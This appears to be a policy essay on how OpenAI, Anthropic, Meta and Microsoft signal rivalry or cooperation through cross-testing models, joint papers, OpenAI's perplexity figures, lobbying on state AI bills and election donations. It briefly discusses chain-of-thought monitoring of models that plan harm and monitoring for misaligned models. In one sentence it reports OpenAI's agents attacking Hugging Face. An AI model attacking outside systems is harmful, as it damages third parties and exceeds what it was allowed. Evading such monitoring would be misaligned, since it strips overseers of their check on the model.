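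Even if the companies had signed, they would have exposed little more than they did in 2025, because the agreement covered only models already on sale. The promise not to keep data would have reduced the exposure further. A developer that stores a rival's answers can train its own model on them, so a cooperative developer has good reason to ask for this promise. But the promise also removes much of what a rivalrous developer would fear, which makes it easier for both types to sign. Such protection can make cooperation possible between companies that distrust each other. For example, The Standard reports in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* that in December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep giving the coding tool access after obtaining stronger protections for its models' outputs.

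Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a second round of mutual tests, with each other or with anyone else. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that AI developers still did much safety testing in-house in November 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Google and Microsoft access to the unreleased Mythos Preview to secure software, not to assess the model's safety.

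Independent assessors now see far more than a competitor did in 2025. According to ITPro, OpenAI's assessors can get source code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). An assessor that sells no competing model can do less with what it learns, so even a developer on good terms with its rivals would choose the assessor for the most sensitive work. The difference in access therefore doesn't necessarily reflect hostility between developers.

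### What would make a test costly to a rivalrous developer?

A developer would reveal the most additional information by letting a rival test its unreleased models. The rival would learn how capable a model was and roughly when to expect it, and could change its own plans before the release. A rivalrous developer would find that hard to accept. But a cooperative one might also refuse, for fear that the knowledge would make the race more dangerous, unless the testers reported only faults in the model's safeguards and not its general performance.

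A developer gave up little in 2025 by letting its rival choose the tests, since any customer can ask a public model whatever it likes. It would give up much more with an unreleased model, because the rival could study the abilities it was most curious about and call this a safety test. But a developer that chose the tests itself could steer attention away from its model's weak points. If the rival is to choose, the two companies therefore need to agree in advance on which subjects are relevant to safety, while leaving the individual questions to the rival.

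A developer that gives up any veto over what a rival publishes about its models takes a different kind of risk. It has to believe that the rival will report the results fairly, so accepting these terms is evidence of trust. It is also evidence of high standards, because a careless developer has more to fear from what the testers are likely to find, even if it bears its rivals no ill will. Acceptance is therefore better evidence of a developer's trust and standards than of whether it is hostile. A careless developer would still face most of the risk if it could redact narrow categories of trade secrets, as Anthropic can with METR's findings.

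If the companies repeated the tests regularly, neither could choose a convenient moment for them, such as the weeks before it replaces its models. Each would also have a reason not to misuse its access to the other's models, because the other could refuse the next round. If they announced the dates in advance, outsiders would notice when one of them dropped out, so a developer that expected to race ahead later would hesitate to start.

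All four features together might expose so much that no developer would agree, as in the last row of the invented example. The companies can adjust how much they expose by changing when the test takes place. A competitor that tests a model two weeks before release gets only two weeks' notice, while one that tests it six months ahead has time to change its own plans. Two developers could start with two weeks and lengthen the period after each round in which neither misused what it saw, much as the parties in Kydd's model move from a small gesture to more important matters.

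## What do shared papers and shared data show?

A developer can also inform its rivals by publishing, without giving them any access to its models. Unlike the confidential warnings within the Frontier Model Forum, a publication reaches every competitor, along with customers and legislators. How much the developer gives up depends on what it publishes. Companies give up almost nothing when their researchers sign a joint paper. A company gives up more by publishing a safety method that also improves a rival's product, or facts about its own progress that help rivals plan.

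### Researchers who sign together

In 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published a paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Developers can read that text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Unite on Safety Warning* reports the researchers' warning that developers could permanently lose this opportunity, and calls the paper an "unprecedented break from corporate rivalry".

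That description goes too far. The warning concerned every company's reasoning models, so it gave no competitor an advantage. An employer would have given something up by promising to keep its models' reasoning readable even when a less readable design performed better, but its researchers cannot make that promise for it by signing a paper.

A second joint paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), made the same limit explicit. Published on 28 September 2026, it argues that AI systems which do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three pioneers of modern AI. Four others hold senior posts at competing companies: Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific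 officer and Dawn Song is a vice president for AI research at Meta. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) notes that all the authors give their own views and not their employers'. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

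The paper therefore bound none of the four companies. Chan and colleagues instead urge policymakers to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei and Altman had promised embedded evaluators two weeks earlier. The paper's summary relies on figures that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, such as the 26% of Anthropic's AI research that its systems completed with only high-level supervision. Competitors could have learned these facts without the paper.

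In such cases the sender is a person, whose views can differ from the company's. Song signed a paper that asks for a speed limit, while Zuckerberg, her chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination. An observer who treated her signature as Meta's would have been wrong about the company's position. The same caution applies to open letters from employees. A large company nearly always has someone willing to sign, and a company that forbade it would look bad to recruits. If 80% of cooperative companies and 70% of rivalrous ones would have a senior signatory, an observer who starts out 40% confident that a company is cooperative should be only 43% confident after finding one.

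Relations between countries show the same gap between researchers and the organisations above them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. China has remained the largest source since, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Over the same period the American and Chinese governments cooperated far less on AI, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Academics may simply work with whoever has the expertise they need.

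A senior researcher's signature can still matter because that person helps decide what the company does. Pachocki signed the September paper in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later he announced a company disclosure by OpenAI. His signature may have been an early sign of the decision to disclose, but rivals could not have known this in September.

### Safety methods that also help a competitor

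A company that publishes a safety method is itself the sender of the signal, and it may give competitors something they can use. How much they gain depends on the topic. Bucknall and colleagues examine this question for rival states and use the term "capability externalities" for safety techniques that also improve a model's performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. This can make harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model more useful, so a competitor that adopts the technique gets a better product.

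A state that shares safety research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help its rival to catch up. It may also reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. These risks differ by topic:

| Topic of cooperation | Main risk of sharing |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The rival's models become more capable |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | The rival learns sensitive national security information |
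| Jointly built infrastructure | The rival plants a backdoor |
| Ways to verify that others keep an agreement | Comparatively low |
| Shared safety protocols | Comparatively low |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well. But sharing work that is safe to share is a poor signal of friendliness, because a hostile party can safely share it too. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies after the Americans shared basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

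A developer that publishes a test for deceptive models benefits if the test helps its competitors avoid a scandal that would hurt the whole industry, and it gives away little that would help them build a stronger model. Publishing an improvement in training is better evidence of willingness to cooperate if competitors could use it to win customers. National secrets matter less between two American companies than between two governments, so the main issue for the companies is whether a shared method makes the rival's models more capable.

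### OpenAI's perplexity series

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki disclosed facts about the company's progress by publishing the perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the disclosure to 22 November 2026. Developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

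Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If this is the natural logarithm, a value of 0.76 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.14 equally likely tokens.

The text for these measurements came from OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the models' training. Some of the values, with one that Microsoft published in reply, are:

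| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | Ability or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

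thezvi points out that in the full series, the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years separate the two models. On this reading, OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through work done after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scores then improved sharply in 2026, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still. OpenAI attributes the recent gains mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automated research. A rival that had given up on pretraining could conclude from the series that it is still worth pursuing, but could not learn how OpenAI achieved the gains.

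Pachocki writes that the disclosure "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considers common safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this. thezvi accepts that the disclosure had a real downside for OpenAI, but quotes Nathan Calvin, who argues that the numbers can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. This does not follow, because OpenAI could have released very sensitive numbers if it expected to gain more than it lost.

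OpenAI had something to gain from the disclosure. Only days earlier, critics had attacked its agreements with four assessors, and the disclosure drew praise from staff at METR, one of the four. The figures also made OpenAI look as if it was progressing rapidly, which appeals to investors and recruits. A competitive developer that believed it was ahead might publish such figures just for that appeal. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is ahead on this measure, because they lack comparable figures for Anthropic and Google.

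Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the chain-of-thought monitors whose loss the researchers had warned about in 2025. He writes "I" when he proposes the limits and "we at OpenAI" when he hopes the data will help with future efforts to control the pace. OpenAI has released the data as a company, but the post does not commit it to stopping at any particular score.

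### Can competitors compare the numbers?

Perplexity covers only part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI concedes that a model that reasons before it answers can do far more without any change in its perplexity score. The score doesn't correspond to a particular task, and nobody knows how low it could go. Near the lowest possible score, small improvements might mean large gains in ability. thezvi adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

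Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company's software may cut text into tokens differently. In an invented example, one model cuts 1,000 bytes of code into 300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another cuts the same code into 250 longer tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90. Multiplying tokens by log-perplexity gives a total uncertainty of 240 for the first model and 225 for the second. The second model predicts the code better, although its published score is worse. Converting these totals to bits and dividing by the number of bytes gives 0.346 bits per byte for the first model and 0.325 for the second. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte instead of perplexity.

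Microsoft was the first large developer to follow OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own text, and the scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman also committed Microsoft to reporting its future progress on a common test set. However, this step was easy for Microsoft because it already had access to OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman called a special case, and the result was good publicity because it placed Microsoft's model close to a recent OpenAI model.

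thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores as well. Anthropic's silence was poor evidence of hostility at that point, because it had listed its shares three days before OpenAI's post and was in a legal quiet period until 14 December. A figure missing from its share prospectus could also have exposed it to lawsuits. Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains similar scores, though he says he has no inside information. If Anthropic continues to withhold them once the legal obstacles have gone, its refusal will be more informative.

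### Why rivals may not believe a warning

Pachocki also warns in his post that he expects new abilities to appear as scores approach 0.70, and current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. His competitors would lose time by acting on the warning, so they have a reason to ask whether OpenAI has exaggerated the danger.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system that warns of danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The laboratories can become trapped if both set too high a threshold of risk for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then leads to no joint action.

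An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A laboratory would lose 10 in a disaster and must give up 3 to run a safety project that prevents it. If both laboratories act, the project is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 30%. A laboratory that acts alone also loses 4 because its rival pulls ahead, which raises the threshold to 70%. Both laboratories initially put the danger at 20%. One of them runs a test that raises an alarm 60% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. An alarm raises its estimate to 60%, which is enough for joint action but not for acting alone.

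It therefore has good reason to warn its rival. But a laboratory whose test was quiet could gain by claiming an alarm and pressing ahead while the rival stopped to deal with it. The rival's response depends on how often it expects such false claims:

| How often the sender claims an alarm after a quiet test | Danger in the rival's estimate after a claim | Does the rival join in? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | Yes |
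| 25% of the time | 35% | Yes |
| 50% of the time | 27% | No |
| Always | 20% | No |

If the rival expects false warnings after more than three in eight of the tests that find nothing, it will ignore even a true warning. The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model discounts exact figures in a similar way.

A laboratory can also mislead by reporting only some of its real results. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that selective disclosure, meant to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in shared evidence. If the laboratory in the example ran 20 independent tests on a harmless method, it would have an 88% chance of getting at least one alarm. A rival that knew only that there had been an alarm should then put the danger at about 22%, hardly more than before. If it saw all 20 results, it would expect about 12 alarms from a dangerous method and two from a harmless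 one, so it could easily tell them apart. When a rival can't find out how many tests a laboratory ran, honest reports of a single alarm lose their value too.

By this standard, OpenAI's series has a point in its favour because it includes the long period with little improvement as well as the recent gains. But OpenAI chose the measure and the test text, and Anthropic cannot rerun the tests on OpenAI's private code.

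According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. Suppose the sender of a false alarm would gain 4 if the rival believed it, but lose 8 in future credibility if the rival found out. On average, the sender loses by lying once the chance of discovery exceeds one third. A rival with a similar model and similar tests is much more likely to find out than one two years behind.

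The rivals best able to check an AI developer's warning are also the ones closest to overtaking that developer. An independent assessor with access to both developers could help by running the same tests on their models and keeping the test text secret so that neither trains on it. Microsoft's score illustrates how much easier comparison is when another company has the same text and tokenizer, although in this case the other company was already an unusually close partner.

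### Which disclosures cost a developer its lead?

A developer that publishes its position in the race may keep its lead but still change how hard its rivals compete. Armstrong and colleagues found that such openness makes a race more dangerous, but according to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, this holds only when decisiveness is high, which means roughly that the strongest competitor is very likely to win. Competitors may relax if they learn they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. The effect of OpenAI's disclosure on safety therefore depends partly on scores that its main rivals have not published.

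A developer gives up some of its lead when it publishes a method that rivals can use. If rivals would have needed eight months to find the method, publishing it at once gives up all eight, while publishing it after six gives up only two. A developer that publishes only old methods therefore gives up little, even if the papers are long and detailed. Publishing the score of an unreleased model gives up more than publishing an old method but less than publishing a new one, because rivals learn that a stronger product is coming and can adjust their plans, but they still have to work out how to match it.

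*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead by working faster, and each would bear all the danger its own research added, so the laboratories would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories pass through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. OpenAI's series is far from this arrangement because it contains scores instead of findings and only Microsoft has answered it.

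A laboratory that published its best methods while its rivals kept theirs secret would give them an advantage and get nothing in return. It might also help criminals or careless newcomers build dangerous models. Even a cooperative developer has good reasons to keep such methods secret, so secrecy is not evidence of hostility. A developer that shared a recent and valuable training method with a competitor, without payment or a similar method in exchange, would give that competitor much stronger evidence of goodwill than any publication so far. It could share the method privately to reduce the risk of misuse, though antitrust law might prevent this.

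## What does lobbying on safety laws reveal about rivalry?

A developer that lobbies for a safety law is trying to bind its rivals as well as itself, whereas publishing a method doesn't constrain rivals. If the law passes, the developer can't easily back out. Lobbying also costs money, and American disclosure rules make some of that spending public. A developer's position on a bill can therefore reveal more than its signature on a pledge.

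Companies report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise, but not necessarily which side they take, so letters and testimony are often better evidence of what a company wants. Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, name their donors in public filings, but politically active non-profits mostly don't have to.

A binding law also protects a developer from rivals that would exploit its restraint, which makes support for the law harder to interpret. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better when both cooperate than when neither does. A developer in either situation would welcome a rule that made everyone cooperate, even though in the prisoner's dilemma it would break a voluntary promise to cooperate. Support for a rule that binds everyone equally therefore shows that a developer prefers a race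 with rules to one without, but not how it regards its rivals.

### Positions on the main bills

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in 2025, rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also requires yearly outside audits. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for the most serious harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Under federal pre-emption, Congress would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

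Developers took these positions, with a dash where a position is unclear:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes; after amendment, thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Lobbied against the bill; later supported the law | Endorsed the bill before the final vote | — |
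| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the final law | Found an early version too broad; supported the final law | — |
| Federal pre-emption | Sought relief from state rules in 2025; now backs state laws until Congress acts | Opposed | Google asked for it in 2025 |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Supported | Opposed | — |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Testified in support | Testified in support; obtained amendments | — |
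| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Endorsed after the legislature had passed them | — | — |

Rivals should give most weight to the positions a company took while a bill could still fail, because a developer that had hoped to kill the bill can praise it afterwards without giving anything up. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI has supported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against it. Both statements can be true. While the bill was still before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. Its support came later, once the bill could no longer fail.

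SB 315 is the most useful case by this standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it before the Senate voted, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the bill required little of them. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Lawmakers also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens have no right to sue under the bill. The House passed it 110 to 0, so the two companies risked little by supporting it.

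Opposing the liability shield was a harder choice, because the shield would have reduced every developer's legal risk, including Anthropic's. Hostility to OpenAI is a poor explanation for Anthropic's opposition unless Anthropic expected OpenAI to need the shield more. Anthropic may have believed that the threat of lawsuits makes developers careful, or it may have valued its reputation for caution more than the legal protection.

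### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing and independent assessment, cybersecurity, incident reports and monitoring for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. They would apply only to the few companies that build the most capable systems. Until Congress acts, Lehane wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later copy, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

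He also endorsed four California bills, two of which Newsom signed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By Lehane's own description, most of the direct duties in these bills fall on other organisations:

- SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors.
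- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.

Only SB 1119 would require much of OpenAI itself, and OpenAI already had a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with some of these protections. Stricter rules for auditors could still help rivals spot careless developers.

Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Alternatively, OpenAI may have accepted mild rules in the hope of avoiding harsh ones after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack made AI look more dangerous and also made a strict law more likely, so the timing fits both explanations. However, OpenAI had already testified for SB 315 in May, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance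 of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, proposed a federal framework based on the state laws. The attack may therefore have sped up the change of policy, but it did not start it.

### Company money and personal money

Two networks of committees fought over AI policy in the elections of 2026. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Public First followed some months later and supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its non-profit arm is called Public First Action. Meta set up committees of its own. The main gifts were:

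| Recipient | From companies that develop AI | From executives, staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Perplexity: $100,000 | Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million; Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders: $50 million |
| Public First and Public First Action | Anthropic: $40 million, none of it for elections | Dario Amodei: $1 million; other Anthropic staff: $2.15 million in one quarter |
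| Meta's committees | Meta: $65 million, less $25 million in refunds | — |
| MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC | — | Greg Brockman: $25 million |
| Democratic Party committees and voter turnout in California | Anthropic: $900,000 | — |

OpenAI itself does not appear in the table. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes its founders as among the largest investors in AI companies generally. The founders have their own reasons to want light regulation, so treating Leading the Future as OpenAI's committee is misleading.

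OpenAI's rivals still can't ignore Brockman's $25 million gift. OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act, but Brockman, its president, helped to fund the campaign that defeated Alex Bores, the politician who wrote the act. His gift is a costlier signal than OpenAI's endorsement, which was free. Because Brockman helps to run OpenAI and signed the White House Accord for it, the gift is some evidence of what its leaders want from government. It is much weaker evidence of how they regard Anthropic.

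Brockman later cancelled a second gift of $25 million. He said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Emarat Al Youm (2026), relaying a Semafor report, describes leaked messages in which employees warned that his politics could drive talented colleagues to Anthropic. Staff had imposed an audience cost on him, and it worked because a competitor was ready to hire them. Competition for researchers thus moved OpenAI's president towards Anthropic's position without making the two companies friendlier.

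Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* found that Anthropic had forbidden Public First from spending its first $20 million gift on election advertisements, which many news outlets had assumed the money would fund. Neither party had disclosed the restriction, and Anthropic did so only after Transformer asked about a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. The restriction may therefore reflect legal advice more than any reluctance to join the election fight. Until the disclosure, Public First appeared to have more money for election advertisements than it did, which probably helped it with other donors and with politicians. Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction openly when it gave another $20 million in July.

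Even restricted donations can help a non-profit spend more on elections. Tax rules generally require a non-profit such as Public First Action to keep political activity below half of its spending. Suppose other donors give it $20 million. With only that money, it could spend just under $10 million on elections. If Anthropic also pays for $20 million of public education, the non-profit can spend almost all of the other donors' money on elections. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

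Meta openly used company money, giving $45 million to a committee that can work in several states and $20 million to one for California (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). It seems to have worried about a patchwork of state rules, and it began in Illinois and in Texas, where it was building three data centres, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Over the summer the committees refunded $25 million, which a Meta spokesperson called part of "adjustments" (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). A donation that can be refunded is not a sunk cost, so rivals should judge a company's resolve by what its committees spend rather than by what it first announces.

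### The elections of 2026

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district is the best evidence for treating the two networks as proxies for rival companies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, based on federal filings. That was 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

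Such clashes were unusual. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the vote that it was the only race so far in which both camps had fought over the same seat, although AI money had gone into 35 elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) counts several contested primaries over the whole year. Networks that existed mainly to hurt each other's sponsors would have opposed each other in more races. After the primaries, both camps mostly avoided close races, and Sledge found that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending went to contested seats in the general election.

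In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed. Two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. The gap is a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. It also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

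If these results make Congress more likely to pass something, even a company that dislikes regulation has reason to support a mild bill. Support will then be weaker evidence of caution than it was in 2025, and open opposition will be more informative. The change may be small, though, because any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, and a determined opponent can still hope to block it there.

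### Raising rivals' costs

A company may ask for regulation because the rules will hurt its competitors more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that this can be profitable even when the company's own costs rise. Suppose a new rule adds $2 per unit to an established firm's costs and $5 per unit to its smaller competitors' costs. The competitors raise their prices or sell less, and if the market price rises by $3 as a result, the established firm earns $1 more on every unit. The tactic works when the price rises by more than the firm's own costs do, and unlike a price war, it doesn't require the firm to lose money first.

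Darren Kimura, who heads the AI company AI Squared, sees this possibility in OpenAI's August 2026 request that California expand SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had just built stronger safeguards of its own, which it said had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. The rule would add little to OpenAI's costs, most of which it had already paid, but could add a lot to those of a company starting from nothing. Kimura calls the result a "moat" around established firms, though he adds that the protections may be needed anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI itself told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb such costs while young ones often cannot.

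The laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have supported do little to protect them from start-ups, because SB 53 and SB 315 put their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This spares smaller companies a cost that would take a larger share of their revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects SB 315 to cover only a handful of companies for now, though a group of start-ups still complained to Illinois lawmakers about the cost of audits. Companies that wanted to hurt small competitors would have asked for a lower threshold, but Lehane has asked Congress to exempt small competitors.

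Between two large developers, what matters is whether the rule falls more heavily on one than on the other. Take the cooperative and the rivalrous developer from the example of testing a rival's models, with enmity of 0.25 and 0.75, and suppose that each welcomes a rival's loss as much as it minds an equal gain. Invented effects of four laws give these results:

| Effect on the developer | Effect on its rival | Value to a cooperative developer | Value to a rivalrous developer | Who supports the law |
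|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Both |
| −1 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | Neither |
| −2 | −4 | −1 | 1 | Only the rivalrous one |
| +1 | +2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Only the cooperative one |

Supporting a law that hurts a developer but hurts its rival more suggests enmity, while supporting one that helps the rival more suggests goodwill. When a law affects both alike, hostile and friendly developers take the same side, so observers learn nothing about enmity. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large developers of closed models, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 affect them in much the same way.

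### Why else might developers disagree?

Two developers on good terms could oppose each other over a bill because they sell different products or disagree about the danger. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Each opposes what the other wants, and money goes to fights with the other side | The Bores primary | OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315; direct clashes were few |
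| Different business models | Positions follow a company's products and the places where it builds | Meta's spending in Texas and California | OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products but disagreed on SB 1047 and the liability shield |
| Different beliefs about risk | Positions stay steady until the evidence of danger changes | Anthropic's support for successive bills; OpenAI's move in 2026 | OpenAI's largest steps also followed public pressure |
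| Raising rivals' costs | Support for rules that a company already meets and others don't | OpenAI's request for monitoring | The revenue threshold spares small competitors |

Different beliefs about risk probably best explain Anthropic's lobbying. It supported SB 53 while its largest competitor lobbied against the bill, and it has asked for stronger rules than those in the laws it endorsed. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments should be able to stop the release of dangerous systems, which could also affect Anthropic's own products, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. But Anthropic sells itself as the careful choice, so its beliefs are hard to separate from its business interests. Its $40 million in policy funding is also only about 0.05% of what it raised in its share offering, so the size of the gifts is weak evidence of how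 strongly it holds these beliefs.

Business interests best explain Meta's support for political candidates. It has data centres to build, and its committees supported candidates of both parties, particularly in states that were considering new AI laws or limits on data centres. This pattern does not suggest that Meta was targeting OpenAI or Anthropic.

When two developers take opposite sides on an AI bill, a rival should therefore change its opinion of how cooperative they are only slightly. Suppose 40% of cooperative developers and 50% of rivalrous ones would take the opposite side from a given competitor. An observer who thinks a developer is 40% likely to be cooperative should lower that estimate to about 35% after such a split.

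### When OpenAI and Anthropic agree

The joint support for SB 315 should be interpreted with the same care. Both companies may fear an accident with a powerful model, whoever causes it. As incumbents, they may also both want a single set of rules, which is cheaper to follow than fifty. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. Similar laws in these three states come close to a national standard, and both companies benefit from a standard they can already meet.

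Companies' positions on federal pre-emption help show whether rivals support safety laws out of shared caution or shared convenience. A company that mainly wants uniform rules should welcome even a weak federal law that replaces state laws. Amodei has called pre-emption "too blunt", which fits caution better than convenience. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws and, in the meantime, encourages states to go further. Its position is harder to interpret because it hasn't had to choose between a weak federal law that removes state rules and a strict one that leaves them in place. If Congress considers such a choice in 2027, OpenAI's letters to the committees will be better evidence of its motives than its general call for regulation.

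If OpenAI and Anthropic support safety laws out of caution or convenience, that doesn't imply they resent each other less. A better test would be whether a developer supports a rule that helps its rivals more than itself. For example, a developer with long experience of dangerous incidents could support a law that made it share the details with every competitor, even though less experienced rivals would learn more from the exchange than it would. OpenAI's September proposals would have developers notify the organisations that their models break into and report serious incidents to the federal government, but not to one another.

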